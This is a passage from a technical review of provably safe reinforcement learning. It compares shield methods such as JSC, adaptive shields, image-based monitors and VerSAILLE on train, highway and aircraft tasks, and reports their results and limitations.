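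If no candidate model is accurate, the algorithm may discard them all. It permits any action that all remaining candidates allow, so when none remain it permits every action, and as written it never restores the constraints. JSC, by contrast, restores its constraints when the model monitor passes again. A false alarm also does more harm here than in JSC, because it can permanently remove the right model. Adding more candidates makes it more likely that one is accurate, but it also leaves fewer actions that all of them allow, and the proof requires at least one such action in every state.

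### Measuring the unknown quantities

A finite set of models is poorly suited to an unknown number that could take any value. Feng and colleagues instead use one model with symbols for the unknown quantities. Their proof covers all values within certain bounds, and the shield tightens those bounds using measurements taken while the system runs.

In one version of their train example, a command u produces an acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. Worn brakes, for instance, would mean a low θ. The shield knows a lower and an upper bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. It permits a command to accelerate only if

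```
x + vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ e
where a = θ_high·u + φ_high   and   b = θ_low·B − φ_high
```

so it assumes the strongest acceleration and the weakest brakes that the bounds allow. With A = B = T = 1 and a speed of 10 metres per second, a train with exactly known brakes could accelerate if it had 71 metres left. If the shield knows only that θ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and that φ is at most 0.1, it requires 102 metres. Once measurements have narrowed this to between 0.95 and 1.05, with φ at most 0.05, it requires 79. A train with 80 metres left would have to brake early in its training but could accelerate later.

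The measurements are noisy, so the bounds are never certain. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the shield averages n independent readings, it adds a margin of

```
σ · z / √n
```

where z depends on the accepted probability of error. For one in a million, z is about 4.75. Noise of 0.1 then calls for a margin of 0.48 with one reading and 0.095 with 25. Each new bound uses up part of a fixed safety budget, and the theorem says that the system stays safe with a probability of at least one minus the whole budget. JSC's guarantee for an accurate model has no such probability attached.

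The agent can learn how to use the budget. On a track of unknown slope, for example, it must weigh many distant readings against a few nearby ones. It must choose without seeing the readings' values. Otherwise it could keep the most favourable reading and discard the rest, which would make the stated probability false.

Feng and colleagues compared their adaptive shield with a fixed one, which never updates its bounds, and with no shield at all. Neither shield allowed a single crash in training or testing. The returns are averages after training:

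| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied tracks, low noise | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on varied tracks, high noise | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot seeking a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

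In these experiments, using a cautious model greatly reduces return, an effect the 2018 paper did not measure. The adaptive shield recovers about half of the lost return on the single hill and nearly all of it for the aircraft. The robot cannot learn its task with the fixed shield because it never finds out where it can safely cross the river.

The equations must still have the right form, the noise must follow the assumed distribution, and the unknown constants must stay constant. In the train example the bounds only tighten, so if the brakes weakened halfway through a journey, the shield would keep using a bound that was no longer true. It has no model monitor to detect the change.

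### Reading positions from images

All these methods take the positions of the relevant objects as given. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) extracted them from images instead. Before reinforcement learning began, they trained an object detector on synthetic pictures made by pasting an image of each object onto a background. During learning, a controller monitor checks each action against the detected positions, and the system replaces any rejected action with a random permitted one. The learner receives the whole image, so it can pursue rewards involving objects the detector doesn't track.

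Hunt and colleagues assume that every detected position is within a distance ε of the true one, and they build this margin into the safety proof. This would fix the problem in the earlier example, where the sensor always reads 2 metres too far. With ε = 2, the guard would calculate that closing leaves 7 metres instead of 9. It needs 8, so it would block the action.

They call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems", which seems too generous. The bound ε is an unproved assumption about a neural network. If the detector misses an obstacle, ε has no detected position to apply to. The theorem also requires the detected positions to move as the equations allow. If the detector's error changes abruptly from one frame to the next, a parked car will seem to jump, which violates this requirement even though each error is smaller than ε.

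Unlike JSC, the method has no model monitor, so the constraints on the learner always apply. A false alarm can't lift them, but the system also can't detect when its model is wrong.

Hunt and colleagues tested the method on four simple simulated tasks. In the first, the agent collects X symbols and avoids O symbols. The second is cruise control, with a follower that must neither hit the leader nor fall too far behind. In the remaining two, the agent crosses a field of obstacles to reach a goal, and in one of these it also cleans up messes on the way. They compared it with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, running without a shield. The figures are medians over at least four training runs:

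| Task | Reward, PPO | Reward, shielded | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and O symbols | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reaching a goal | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Cleaning up messes | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The cruise control result is the most useful one for judging the 2018 paper. Fulton and Platzer's follower almost always fell behind, but the later study's shielded follower earned nearly twice as much reward as the unshielded one, so a shield of this kind need not make the follower too cautious. In the mess-cleaning task, hitting an obstacle creates new messes, and the agent earns a reward for each one it cleans up, so an unshielded learner can increase its reward by causing collisions. The shield prevents this because its constraints don't depend on the reward. Both learners did poorly on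 the last two tasks, so the results show little about how well a shielded agent could perform there.

### A neural network on a simulated highway

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied JSC to a simulator they had not written, as part of a case study for the ABZ 2025 conference. A neural network drives a car along a highway by choosing to brake, idle or accelerate. Their proof covers a single lane with one other car, whose speed may vary, and allows for irregular reaction times and varying brake strength.

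They describe three ways to use the controller monitor. VeriPhy uses the network's chosen action unless the monitor rejects it, in which case it uses a fixed fallback, here braking. JSC uses the permitted action to which the network gives the highest probability. If the network gives accelerating a probability of 50%, idling 40% and braking 10%, and the monitor rejects only accelerating, VeriPhy would brake but JSC would idle. The third method, VerSAILLE, checks the network against the monitor before deployment.

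Prebet and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the car in front made an emergency stop, all starting from states in which a collision was still avoidable. The network alone crashed in 99.6% of them and earned an average reward of 5.4. With either VeriPhy or JSC, it never crashed and earned 16.5. JSC also had no crashes in the simulator's ordinary traffic, where it matched the best reward. JSC idled in 6.3% of time steps and VeriPhy never did, but both earned the same reward in the emergency stops.

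Prebet and colleagues did, however, modify the 2018 version of JSC, because the simulator departed from the model so often that the usual model monitor would have switched the shield off in most states. They replaced the monitor with a check that the current state satisfies the proof's invariant. They also had to loosen the invariant's speed limits, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. With the new check, the constraints stay in force after an unexpected event as long as the car can still stop in time. This is good evidence against releasing the learner whenever the model monitor fails, because under the original rule the network would have driven unshielded most of the time, and it crashed in nearly every emergency stop.

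The proof covers the written specification, which the simulator does not follow, so it does not support Prebet and colleagues' claim that the two methods "provably" avoid these crashes. The evidence for the simulator is 1,000 runs without a crash, which is compatible with a crash rate of up to about 0.3%.

Some of the mismatches were basic. The brake command slows the car in the specification, but in the simulator's default configuration it lowers a target speed by 5. If the car is travelling at 10 with a target of 20, "braking" lowers the target to 15 and the car speeds up. Prebet and colleagues switched to a configuration with direct braking and trained a new network. The simulator also assumed full braking power, although the specification allows for less. Its cars rarely braked hard, so the network had little chance to learn about emergency stops.

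### Verifying the network before deployment

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced VerSAILLE. It reduces the safety of a trained network to one formula:

```
invariant → controller monitor
```

The formula must hold for every input when the action is the network's output. For cruise control, the network must choose a permitted action at every gap and speed from which the follower can still avoid a collision. If it does, the safety proof for the nondeterministic controller also covers the network, for journeys of any length, and the car needs no runtime check on its actions. Teuber and colleagues used this method to prove safety in some scenarios from a standard benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance. In others, they found the network unsafe and listed all the regions where it fails.

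Prebet and colleagues trained a second highway network with many more emergency stops, and it had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car. The verifier still found 11,059 regions of inputs in which the network could choose an unsafe action. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. In 221 cases the car would have crashed even if it had braked at once, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these spurious crashes, which disappeared with finer steps.

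The computation needed for this analysis grows exponentially with the size of the network, and the second highway network had only two layers of 16 neurons. VerSAILLE also applies to a finished network, so it does not protect the system during training, and any retraining requires a new check. A runtime shield has neither limitation, but it needs a safe alternative whenever it rejects an action.

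### The method's place in verified AI

*Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2022) splits a verification problem into a model of the system, a model of its environment and a specification of correct behaviour. For a learned controller, the system is often the hardest of these to handle, because a large network has no short description that a prover could work with. JSC avoids this difficulty because its theorem holds for any learner, so nobody has to analyse the network, and a bigger network doesn't require a new proof.

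The guarantee then depends on the environment model and the specification. The highway study shows how easily the model can be wrong, even when the environment is a program that anyone can read. The specification can leave something out. In the 2018 cruise control model, safety means not hitting the car in front, so braking hard always counts as safe, whatever is behind. The highway proof does cover a car behind, but only one other car at a time. Its fallback is to brake if that car is ahead and to accelerate if it is behind. The proof does not cover a driver with cars close ahead and behind, who might need to do both.

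Recent work on dL has made progress in comparing models with real software. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studied Autoware, an open-source driving platform also used on real vehicles. Its steering and speed controller is conventional, not learned. Ishii proved safety for a simplified model and then checked recorded simulator runs against the model's assumptions. The software reached its target points to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed. A shield for a learned controller on such a platform would need similar measurements to determine how much error its monitors must allow for.

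Writing the proofs has also become cheaper. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 propose proof scripts, run them in KeYmaera X and revise them after each failure. The system proved all five case studies, none of which KeYmaera X could prove automatically, within a budget of $24 for language model calls. One of the five had taken a human expert three days. For four of them, the system also worked out which control choices are safe, which the person writing the model normally has to do. KeYmaera X checks every proof, so nobody has to trust GPT-5, but the engineer still has to supply accurate equations of motion.
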